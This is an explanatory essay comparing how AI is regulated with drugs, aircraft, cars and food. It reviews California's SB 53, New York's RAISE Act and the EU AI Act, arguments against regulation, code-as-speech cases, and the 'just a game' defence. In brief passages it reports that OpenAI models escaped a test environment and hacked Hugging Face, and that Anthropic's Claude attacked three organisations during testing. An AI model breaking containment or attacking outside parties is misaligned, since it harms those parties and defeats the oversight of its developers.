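# Why AI is treated as unregulable: the "just a game" argument and what companies tell courts and investors

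## How other industries are held to account, and where AI stands

A company is accountable for a product when it has to meet a standard, show that it met the standard, and face consequences if it did not. Makers of medicines, aircraft, cars and food have been accountable in all three ways for decades. Software companies have mostly faced fewer of these demands, and AI developers inherited that lighter treatment.

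AI is treated as unregulable partly because of how companies describe their products. They may tell a court or regulator that a digital product is a game, a tool, or a platform where other people do things, then tell investors that the same product is about to remake the economy. Critics say companies use the two descriptions to escape duties that everyone else has. Companies answer that the descriptions often concern different things and that both can be true. It is hard to judge this dispute without knowing what the ordinary duties are and how many already apply to AI.

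### How makers answer for their products

Under pre-market approval, the strictest form of regulation in common use, nobody may sell a product until a public authority has accepted evidence that it is safe. Medicines are the standard example, and in the United States the authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The US rule came out of two disasters, the first in 1937, when a Tennessee company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent and more than a hundred people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA safety evidence before they sold a new drug, though an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time.

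Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. By 1960 it was on sale in 46 countries. Third Bit's *Regulation Works*, a history of safety rules, recounts how the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more data while it pressed her to approve the drug. In the countries that had allowed the drug, at least 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other damage. Although it never went on sale in the United States, Congress tightened the law in 1962. A manufacturer now has to show that a drug is both safe and effective, and can't sell it until the FDA explicitly approves it.

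Aircraft go through certification, in which an authority checks a design against detailed written standards. Federal certification dates from the 1920s. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, which led Congress to create the modern regulator, the Federal Aviation Agency (now Administration), two years later. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, described how the system works in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the transcript of a debate from late 2025. The agency asks a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, such as that a turbine blade has a particular chemistry and conforms to a particular technical standard. It does not ask for proof that a plane will never crash, which nobody could provide. Some of the rules also cover how a supplier manages risk inside its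 own business. This system depends on somebody having already worked out what a good turbine blade is.

The FDA and the aviation regulator are both strict by American standards. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of restrictive terms in each federal agency's rules as a rough measure of strictness, and places both at the 98th percentile.

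Cars work differently, which people who compare AI with other industries often miss. An American car maker needs no approval before it sells a new model. The maker itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. The main public check comes after sale, when the regulator can order a recall, requiring the maker to notify owners of a safety defect and repair it for free. This system followed Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, above all the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension made it prone to rolling over. General Motors hired detectives to find damaging information about Nader, and its president had to apologise before the Senate. Congress passed the car safety act in 1966, when more than 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. According to Galloway (2023), in *Guardrails*, the death rate halved between 1966 and 2021, though the regulator can hardly take credit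 for all of that.

A food shop needs a licence and has to let inspectors in. In New York, even the owner of a taco cart must get a licence, take a food safety course and pass a health department inspection before selling anything, as the Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. The inspector checks the kitchen, but nobody has to approve the recipes.

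The remaining instrument, the injury lawsuit, needs no regulator. Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for injuries caused by defective products, and in its strict form the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. It applies to every industry, but it can be very slow. Researchers tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but tobacco companies could defeat individual smokers in court by arguing that they had chosen the risk. The largest cigarette makers settled in 1998, only after states sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. According to Third Bit, the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years.

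### The sandwich-shop claim

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, compares the regulation of AI with that of sandwich shops. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public wants it. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) quotes him calling AI the only American industry that makes powerful technology and is "less regulated than sandwiches—basically not regulated at all". He said that a health inspector must check a new sandwich shop near Times Square for rats before its first sale, but that nobody has to inspect or approve superintelligence before its release.

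That same week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried another version of his comparison, that US AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". In the debate with Ball, he said there were "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence". The blog worldspiritsockpuppet repeated the idea as a claim about a sandwich shop.

The claims about superintelligence and about AI companies are different. No law regulates superintelligence by name, but nobody was selling it when Tegmark spoke. AI companies do exist, so we can check which rules bind them. "Less regulated" could mean fewer rules, smaller penalties, or later involvement by the authorities. The Times Square story is about timing, namely whether anyone has to approve a product before it is first sold. That seems the fairest reading of "less regulated", and it is also the one that makes the claim strongest.

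Some of Tegmark's supporting details are wrong. He said in the debate that companies always have to satisfy independent scientists before selling cars, drugs or aircraft, but American car regulation doesn't work that way. He also said that thalidomide had maimed over 100,000 American babies. That figure is at least several times too high for the whole world, and much further off for the United States, which had not approved the drug. These mistakes don't invalidate the comparison, but they make the regulation of other industries look more uniform than it is.

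Ball replied in part that America over-regulates sandwiches. His better point was that the sandwich shop uses computers to help bring in its ham and bread, and nobody regulates the computers for that role. The law treats them as general-purpose technology and regulates the uses that can hurt people. The two men disagree largely about whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) should be treated like the shop's computers or like its kitchen.

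### What binds AI developers in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States sets safety standards for general-purpose AI models, but general law still applies to them. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every trade, including software, and people injured by a product can sue. Ball argued to Tegmark that a company that recklessly releases a dangerous system already faces civil liability. OpenAI and Google were already defending lawsuits over physical harm that plaintiffs blamed on chatbots, and Ball expected the companies to lose some of them. But he conceded that liability would be inadequate if someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, because a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and leave the victims mostly unpaid. Federal officials can also use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, as when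 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but such case-by-case action does not create a standing safety rule.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. The act covers companies that have trained, or started to train, models above a high threshold of computing power, with heavier duties for large developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and respect new protections for whistleblowers.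 They must also update the framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, as ZwillGen (2025) notes, and the law forbids false statements about that risk.

SB 53 falls well short of drug law in two ways. First, it targets "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that harms one teenager is therefore left to ordinary injury law. Second, each company writes its own framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published promises, but it does not decide how demanding those promises should be. That matters more if the promises are getting weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the largest companies had weakened key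 safety commitments. The finding comes from Tegmark's own institute, which is a party to the argument, though it also gave Anthropic its best grade, a C+.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish and follow risk frameworks and report safety incidents. The state's financial regulator will write detailed rules and enforce them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that developers will file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office that supervises them, an arrangement California lacks. Legislators removed an early draft's requirement that developers hire outside auditors.

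Both laws face some federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. *Article 55* adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. They must also report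 serious incidents without undue delay and keep their models secure. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it and Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

For a year, nobody could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider gets a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

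It is unclear how strictly the European Commission will enforce the AI Act. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls dialogue with the companies its "first tool of choice". The AI Office, which has to check the work of several of the richest companies in the world, had only 145 staff in July, 38 of them on the AI safety team.

The first serious test may come soon. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has said that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January.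 The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the models in question were still unreleased, the companies have a decent argument that the duties had not yet begun. But Article 55 expressly requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and those words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Neither reading looks obviously wrong. If the companies' reading prevails, the rules would not cover the most capable systems during the period when their makers know least about them.

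Another part of the Act is closer to aircraft certification. It will require AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or medical devices to pass a conformity assessment. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this requirement to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

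The table sets a New York sandwich shop and an American drug maker beside a developer of frontier models, as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Sandwich shop (New York) | Drug maker (US) | Frontier AI developer (US) | Frontier AI developer (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | None for the sandwich | FDA must approve each new drug | None | None, but the developer must notify the Commission of its most advanced models |
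| Certification or set standards | Hygiene code | Manufacturing standards | California: the company's own published framework | Legal duties and a voluntary code; conformity assessment for sensitive uses from December 2027 |
| Licence and inspection | Both, before opening | Factory registration and inspection | No licence; incident reports to California | No licence; Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
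| Recall or closure | Health department can close the shop | FDA can withdraw approval | No recall power specific to AI | Commission can request withdrawal or recall and fine a refusal |
| Injury lawsuits | Yes | Yes | Yes, with their reach in dispute | Yes; new rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026 |

Tegmark spoke only of the United States, but his point about permission before the first sale still holds there, and it holds in Europe too. A developer that finishes a new general-purpose model does not have to wait for any authority to accept evidence that it is safe, whereas a food shop has to wait at least until someone has looked at its kitchen.

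Tegmark's phrase "basically not regulated at all" was already too strong for the United States in 2025, given injury and consumer law, and California's statute has since made it less accurate. In Europe it had stopped being true four months before he said it. Measured by the largest possible penalty, AI companies are regulated more heavily than sandwich chains, since no health inspector can fine a chain 3% of its worldwide turnover for an unsafe recipe. The contrast with drug makers is more telling, because they face every instrument in the table and must submit evidence that meets a standard set by someone else.

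### When two accounts of a product contradict each other

What a maker says about a product can affect which of these instruments apply to it. Under American law, peppermint tea on a grocery shelf is a food. If the label on the same tea promises to cure a bowel disease, the tea becomes a drug, which the seller may not market without approval. A company therefore has good reason to choose its words carefully for each audience, and describing one product in two ways proves little.

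Two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same product, the same time and the same property. Suppose an AI company tells investors that its models will do the work of lawyers within five years, and tells users that its chatbot is not a lawyer. The first statement is about future models and the second is about the present one, so both can be true. Or suppose the company tells investors that its current model is extraordinarily capable, and warns customers that the same model makes mistakes. Both statements are about the same model at the same time, but capability and reliability are different properties, so a very capable model can still be unreliable.

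A company's statements to investors and to a court contradict each other only if they make opposing claims about the same version of a product, the same use and the same time. For example, a company would contradict itself if it told investors in March that the current version of its chatbot gives dependable medical answers, and told a court that month that nobody could reasonably depend on that version for medical answers.

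## The arguments that AI cannot or should not be regulated

When a company calls its product a game or a tool, many listeners already doubt that governments should supervise software at all. Some think regulating AI is impossible, some think it is unwise, and some think it is unnecessary because existing law already covers the harm. People often make all three claims at once, though the claims partly conflict. Anyone who trusts existing law to deal with AI has accepted that law can govern it. A rule that nobody could enforce would not slow the industry much, although it might still burden the firms that chose to obey it.

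### The claim that regulation is impossible

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan makes a serious case that AI cannot be regulated in Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), a podcast that reissued an interview from about the end of 2023. Regulators know what a financial derivative is when they write a rule for it, but a rule for AI has to cover a technology that nobody fully understands and whatever it turns into next. AI is also cheap to copy, whereas enriching uranium is very expensive. Mullainathan guessed that training a language model cost between $100,000 and $50 million, and said the cost was falling. Even if regulators perfectly controlled OpenAI, Google and Meta, they would not reach developers in China or anyone in Iran who can download a free model.

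His host, the economist Luigi Zingales, replied that AI was an oligopoly, because OpenAI would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft if anybody could enter the market. By the time of the reissue, the Chinese company DeepSeek had claimed to match OpenAI's performance at a fraction of the cost, and Zingales said that he had been wrong. He may have conceded too much, because in December 2026 the best freely downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Rules for the leading developers therefore can't control what everyone will have next year, but they do cover the most capable systems while those systems are ahead. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 also showed that a government can take a finished general-purpose model off the market.

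The argument that regulation is too slow for AI has better evidence. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during negotiations, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Few AI products from 2021 resemble those sold now.

One answer is to write rules about effects. Jang points out in *We can't regulate AI* that Congress did not need to understand steam engines to require in 1887 that railway fares be "reasonable and just". This approach is harder to apply to some of AI's dangers, which nobody yet knows how to measure, than to fares, which anyone can read off a ticket. But that is a reason to expect mistakes in the rules, which is a much weaker claim than that AI cannot be regulated. Mullainathan himself did not want governments to do nothing.

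### The claim that regulation is unwise

People who call regulation unwise usually start from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, a newsletter article from November 2023, illustrates their reasoning with an analogy it calls too glib. In the analogy, someone has just invented the hammer, and critics want every buyer to get a licence in case people start hitting each other. The alternative is to sell hammers freely, make assault a crime and pay for police, which lets more people build things, since most of them will never hit anybody.

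President Biden's executive order on AI, the critics' target at the time, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but did not stop anyone from building them. The critics called the number an arbitrary limit on progress. One critic of the order was Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who worked with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The number is still a weak point, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing, and more models of that ability can fall below a fixed threshold as time passes.

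The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes a fuller version of the case in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, which tends to go wrong in predictable ways. Lawmakers cannot gather the scattered and changing knowledge that a detailed rule needs. A few large companies care intensely about the details while the public barely notices them, so the companies shape the rule. Changing the rule is then so slow that agencies stop trying, and the rule stays fixed to an old version of the technology.

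Dickinson's example of harm to small firms is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it didn't have the means to comply. In a clip that Chicago Booth Review plays, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups, recalls Biden officials telling him not to fund AI start-ups because two or three big companies would run the field under government control. This is his own paraphrase of what they said, and he had money at stake.

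The Mississippi case is evidence, but only about a law that applied to small platforms as well as big ones. Legislators can exempt small companies. California's and New York's laws on frontier models target developers that pass 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to FKKS's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*. Those thresholds exclude nearly every start-up. Companies that can shape a rule may also weaken it, so the theory of capture predicts weak rules as readily as burdensome ones.

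Another argument is that if rules slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on, China will take the lead and gain the power to decide how the world uses AI. A 2019 White House statement, quoted on Jang's page, made a version of this argument when it urged Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models". Elsewhere on the page, Kathryn Mueller replies that societies can refuse a technology, and that most people would be happy to lose a race to build dystopian surveillance tools. This is a good answer for facial recognition but a poor one for general-purpose models, because the people who worry about China are thinking of military and economic strength, which few countries would give up by choice.

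Mueller's comparison with cars is stronger. Manufacturers resisted rules on seat belts and other safety features, and the industry survived them. Some rules slow companies less than others, and publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A rule on selling a product, unlike a rule on making it, binds a Chinese company selling in America as much as an American one. The race argument is strongest against a heavy restriction on development that one country adopts alone.

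### The claim that existing law is enough

In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas argues that the law should deal with problems and leave technologies alone. Governments, for example, let people make knives and punish those who kill with them. Nobody has seriously tried to regulate all software under one set of rules, because the rules would have to cover both a nuclear reactor's controls and a schoolchild's game of noughts and crosses. He thinks AI is just as varied. He adds that ordinary software errors had done far more damage than AI, and that few people were demanding a regulator for those errors.

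Mullainathan's proposal gives this idea some support. He would leave the algorithm unregulated and make whoever uses it fully liable for the result. A hospital whose chatbot gave patients bad medical advice would be liable exactly as if a nurse had given it. Hospitals would become much more cautious, and he thinks they should. Using a computer would not by itself exempt anyone from liability, but legislators could deliberately grant exceptions, for example to let algorithms read X-rays for people who have no access to a doctor.

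This is the most persuasive of the three claims, and much of the law already works this way. But it holds only if the user can see the danger and pay for the damage. A hospital can check a sample of a chatbot's answers, but it can't check how the developer trained the model or what the model will do after the next update. Some possible harms are also too large for any user to pay for, as Dean Ball conceded to Max Tegmark about a pandemic.

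AI models can also cause harm before they have any customers. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, no hospital, bank or school had deployed them. A defender of existing law could fairly answer that OpenAI was itself the user and that hacking is already illegal, but that law applies only after the break-in and gives an inspector no reason to examine the test environment beforehand.

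### Why regulating "numbers on computers" feels strange

These arguments are not specific to AI. Some people also said that rules for medicines would slow progress, help big companies and come from officials who don't understand chemistry. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI and writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, noticed this and looked for another explanation of why AI has so few rules. She guesses that "regulating the motion of numbers on computers feels unnatural to most people". Ideas and information seem as if they should be free, and they also seem not quite real and unable to do anything by themselves. She expresses the feeling as "Are you seriously going to regulate the doing of math?" It makes regulation look both hopeless and overbearing.

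Grace likes the freedom of the internet, where she can publish without a blogging permit. But she thinks the intuition that activity on computers should go unregulated is wrong, because computer calculations constantly move physical things, and more so every year. She asks what would happen if companies were breeding new living creatures that could already match people at many tasks. It is hard to believe governments would respond to them as they have responded to AI.

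The remark about maths is accurate but incomplete. A trained model is a huge file of numbers, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding them. But bank transfers and radiotherapy dose calculations are arithmetic too, and a law against fraud is not usually seen as regulating addition. Describing an activity by its smallest steps leaves out the people it affects, who are the reason for having a law.

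One reader replied to Grace that banking now happens largely online and remains among the most regulated parts of the economy. Her post partly allows for this by making an exception for "things that involve money or Europe". The exception fits her theory, because money feels real to people in a way that most data doesn't. The same reader suggested a simpler explanation, that AI is new. Many industries that are heavily regulated today had few rules in the eighteenth century, and serious rules for social media are arriving only about 20 years after the technology. Another reader complained that American law has separate crimes for theft, vandalism and destruction of property offline, but handles nearly everything online under one vague statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

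Newness and unreality could both contribute, but they predict slightly different things. If newness were the only cause, old software would have rules and new software would not. Governments have instead regulated software that flies planes or moves money, whatever its age, while ordinary office programs have gone decades without a licence or an inspector. This supports Grace's explanation, unreality, though the slow arrival of rules for social media supports her reader's, newness. Both explanations are only plausible guesses, and Grace calls hers speculation.

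### From the independence of cyberspace to code as speech

The feeling that AI cannot be regulated has a precedent in early arguments about the internet. In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was angry about a new American telecommunications law that punished indecency online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace and no means of enforcement that its inhabitants needed to fear. He wrote that legal ideas about property, identity and movement did not apply there because they "are based on matter" and cyberspace contained none.

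Barlow's declaration claims both that governments can't regulate the online world and that they have no right to. But he conceded that governments would go on ruling people's bodies. Software that steers an aircraft or advises a patient acts on bodies, so his own argument doesn't protect it. Later events weakened the rest of his argument. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules the next year, but it did so under the constitution of a government he had told to stay out. Much of the freedom that followed came from Section 230 of the same telecommunications law, under which online services are generally not treated as the publisher of what others provide.

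Judge Frank Easterbrook made a calmer argument that year at a conference on the law of cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) said that such a subject was no more needed than a "law of the horse". Courts hear plenty of cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a lawyer understands those cases by studying contracts, licensing and injury in general. He added that lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false and that his own knowledge would be out of date within five years, so it was futile to tailor the law to the technology. He still wanted the law to set clear general rules, above all about property, and then let people bargain. Dickinson and Arkoudas argue along similar lines.

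Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, answered both camps. A ban on selling pornography to children works tolerably well in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not see who was requesting a page. Many people concluded that the online world was unregulable by nature. Lessig replied that it had no nature, since programmers had designed it that way and could design it differently, and a government could push them to do so. He identified four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, prices, and the way a place is built, which online means its code. Law can act on people directly or through the other three.

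His point applies to AI with little change. A developer can keep a model on its own computers, where it can correct the model or switch it off, or it can publish the model's file for anyone to copy, after which nobody can recall it. Mullainathan's worry about copies in Iran applies fully to published models and much less to those the developer keeps. How far a government can control a model therefore depends partly on whether the developer publishes it, and the law can influence that choice.

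American judges had to decide whether code was a form of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed an export licence. A different department took over the rules in 1996 but kept the licence requirement. Putting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it. Officials decided whether each application was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to pass the case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused could not go to court. The rules required a licence for code on a floppy disk but not for the same code printed on paper.

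In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges held that the US licensing rules for exporting encryption software violated the constitutional right to free speech. Cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges had "no doubt" that a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would face the same scrutiny. The legal version of the argument that "you can't regulate maths" draws heavily on that comparison.

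The ruling was much narrower than the slogan. The judges said much software is not expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a machine runs. They objected to requiring a licence to publish that officials could grant or refuse at their discretion, without proper review. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a device for making messages secret, and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

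The court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened its rules, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he no longer had standing to sue.

A ruling by another appeal court, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), is the better guide. A law professor had sued so that he could post encryption programs on his website, and the court also held that the constitution protects source code. But the judges said that what code does still matters when a court weighs a regulation, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. They sent the case back without deciding whether it did in this case.

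Neither case settles much about AI models. Both courts protected source code because people read it, and nobody reads the billions of numbers in a trained model to learn what its maker thinks. The numbers look more like object code on that reasoning. A researcher who publishes a model for others to study would have a stronger claim to protection than a company that rents one out. Code protected as speech is still subject to law, though the protection limits what a government may do and how.

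### The right to compute

Since 2025 some American states have tried to turn the intuition into a statutory right. Governor Greg Gianforte of Montana signed the first such law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state or local restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts normally reserve that test for restrictions on fundamental rights, and many laws fail it. The act defines computational resources very broadly, including hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and networks, and its definition of government action includes permits and tests.

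The act counts some interests as compelling, including stopping fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and preventing the nuisances that data centres cause. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but only after putting the system into service. An earlier version of the bill's title, still visible in the final print with its replacement, included a requirement for "shutdown capabilities". Chatbots fall outside the critical category if their terms of use forbid unlawful content.

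Supporters say that the burden of proof should fall on the government, as it does under these laws. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that citizens should not have to ask officials whether a technology is lawful. Instead, officials should have to justify each new restriction, and they should target illegal conduct rather than the tool. ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, is a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* adds that the laws keep safety rules where they are needed, often through risk policies and human oversight. Montana's act requires a risk policy but does not mention human oversight.

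The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* counts five more bills of this kind in four other states, two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most are based on ALEC's model. New Hampshire's House passed one of them by voice vote, according to Business NH Magazine's *'Right to Compute' Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*. A similar bill in Idaho had already failed in committee. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Support Center, objects in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that Americans have no absolute right to do anything, which is why cities can ban smoking indoors.

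It is uncertain how much Montana's law will block. It does not bind the federal government, and a later legislature can repeal it. A requirement to publish a safety plan, like California's, probably doesn't restrict anybody's use of a computer. Requiring a state licence to train large models plainly would, and Montana would then have to prove that no milder rule could work. That is difficult to prove for a danger that has not yet happened, so the law is the greatest obstacle to rules that require advance approval, like those drug makers face.

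### Software that governments already regulate

Governments already supervise the code in aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the software in American planes under guidelines called DO-178C, which European and Canadian regulators also use, according to Arkoudas. The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each system failed, which determines which of five levels the software falls into. The levels range from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety.

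The manufacturer then writes a plan for building and checking the software and agrees on it with the FAA. Its engineers write down what the software must do and link every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They must remove or explain any code that serves no requirement. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Level A tests must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. People who did not write the code must check much of the work. The FAA reviews the evidence in stages and approves the software as part of a particular aircraft. If the manufacturer later changes the software, it must work out what else the change affects and test that again.

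The system can fail. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had rated a malfunction of that software as less than catastrophic, and this mistake at the first step weakened all the later ones. The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. After the crashes, it grounded the plane for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software.

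The FDA supervises software in medical devices, including products that keep changing. Since 2022 the law has let it approve a plan for future updates together with the device. The maker sets out what it will change and how it will test the result, and it needs no new application as long as it follows the plan. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. An EU law that has applied since January 2025 requires banks to test their computer systems and report serious failures. Supervisors can also examine the outside technology companies on which banks depend most. In 2011, American supervisors told banks to keep a list of the mathematical models they use and to have people other than the developers check them.

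The claim that software cannot be regulated has been false for decades. The claim that regulation slows development is better supported. Aircraft software changes slowly and is expensive to write, partly because of the rules that govern it. Passengers seem to accept that trade-off, but it would be harder to defend for a program that drafts emails.

These regimes each begin with a purpose, so they don't show how to regulate a general-purpose model before anyone knows its use. The FAA can't assign a level to software until it knows what the software will do in the plane, and the FDA judges a device against the use its maker claims. A language model has no complete list of requirements, and no engineer can explain why any one of its billions of numbers is there. California, New York and the EU have tried starting instead from the scale or ability of the model itself. This lets them ask a developer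 about its security, testing and accidents, but they still can't judge whether the model is fit for a purpose that nobody has stated.

A company that builds a model into a heart monitor has to satisfy the FDA, but it mostly does not have to if it offers the same model to the public as a companion or as entertainment. Rules that depend on use therefore give a developer a reason to avoid claiming any particular use for its product, or to claim only a trivial one.

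## The argument that it is only a game

Play is about the most trivial use a company can claim for a product. Game makers still have ordinary duties, such as not selling a console that catches fire, but few legislators have thought that games needed inspection. The "just a game" argument extends that leniency to any digital product that its maker can describe as play, fiction or entertainment.

The argument rests on three premises: nothing real happens in play, players know this and consent, and fiction is protected expression. If nothing real happened, nobody suffered harm. If the players consented, they may have suffered harm but have no right to complain. If the law protects the product as expression, a court can't make the company pay even when the harm is real and the victim didn't consent. Any one of these premises would be enough to excuse a company, so each has to be tested separately.

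### Nothing real happens

The scholarly version of this premise is the "magic circle". In *Homo Ludens* (1938), the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga wrote that play happens in a space apart from ordinary life, where special rules apply. He listed the magic circle as one example of such a space, along with the card table, the stage and the tennis court. The game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman later used the term for the whole idea. For example, bluffing in poker isn't fraud, and boxers do things in the ring that would be crimes in the street.

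But Huizinga's list also included the court of justice, which has its own dress and rules and can send people to prison. Special rules inside a space don't stop what happens there from having effects outside it. To escape responsibility on this ground, a company would have to show that the particular harm stayed inside the game, which is usually true when a player loses a virtual sword but not when a player loses rent money.

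Losing a virtual object can be a real loss. In 2007 two teenagers in the Dutch city of Leeuwarden kicked a 13-year-old boy and threatened him with a knife until he logged in to RuneScape, an online fantasy game, and gave up an amulet and a mask that his character owned. The defence argued that the objects were only data, without physical existence or economic value. In January 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that taking them was theft. The boy had put time and effort into getting the objects, so they had value to him. He alone had controlled them, and the attackers took that control away. The court had decided in 1921 that a person could steal electricity, so theft did not require a physical object.

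RuneScape lets players win objects from each other in combat, and the ruling did not make that a crime. The attackers had used a method outside the game. A game's rules can therefore still excuse what players do to each other, as long as they follow those rules. The ruling did not address what the game's company owed anyone.

The premise has had more success in American gambling law. Roblox is an online service where people play games built by other users, and it is very popular with children. Some parents sued it, alleging that their children had lost money gambling with Robux, its virtual currency. In October 2025 a federal judge rejected their claims that Roblox was automatically negligent because it had broken gambling laws. He did so because nobody had applied those laws to games that exist purely online, according to MLex's *Roblox wins dismissal of US child-gaming lawsuit* (2025).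 He dismissed only part of the case, according to Mealey's *Parents' Unlawful Gambling Class Claims Against Roblox Dismissed By Judge* (2025).

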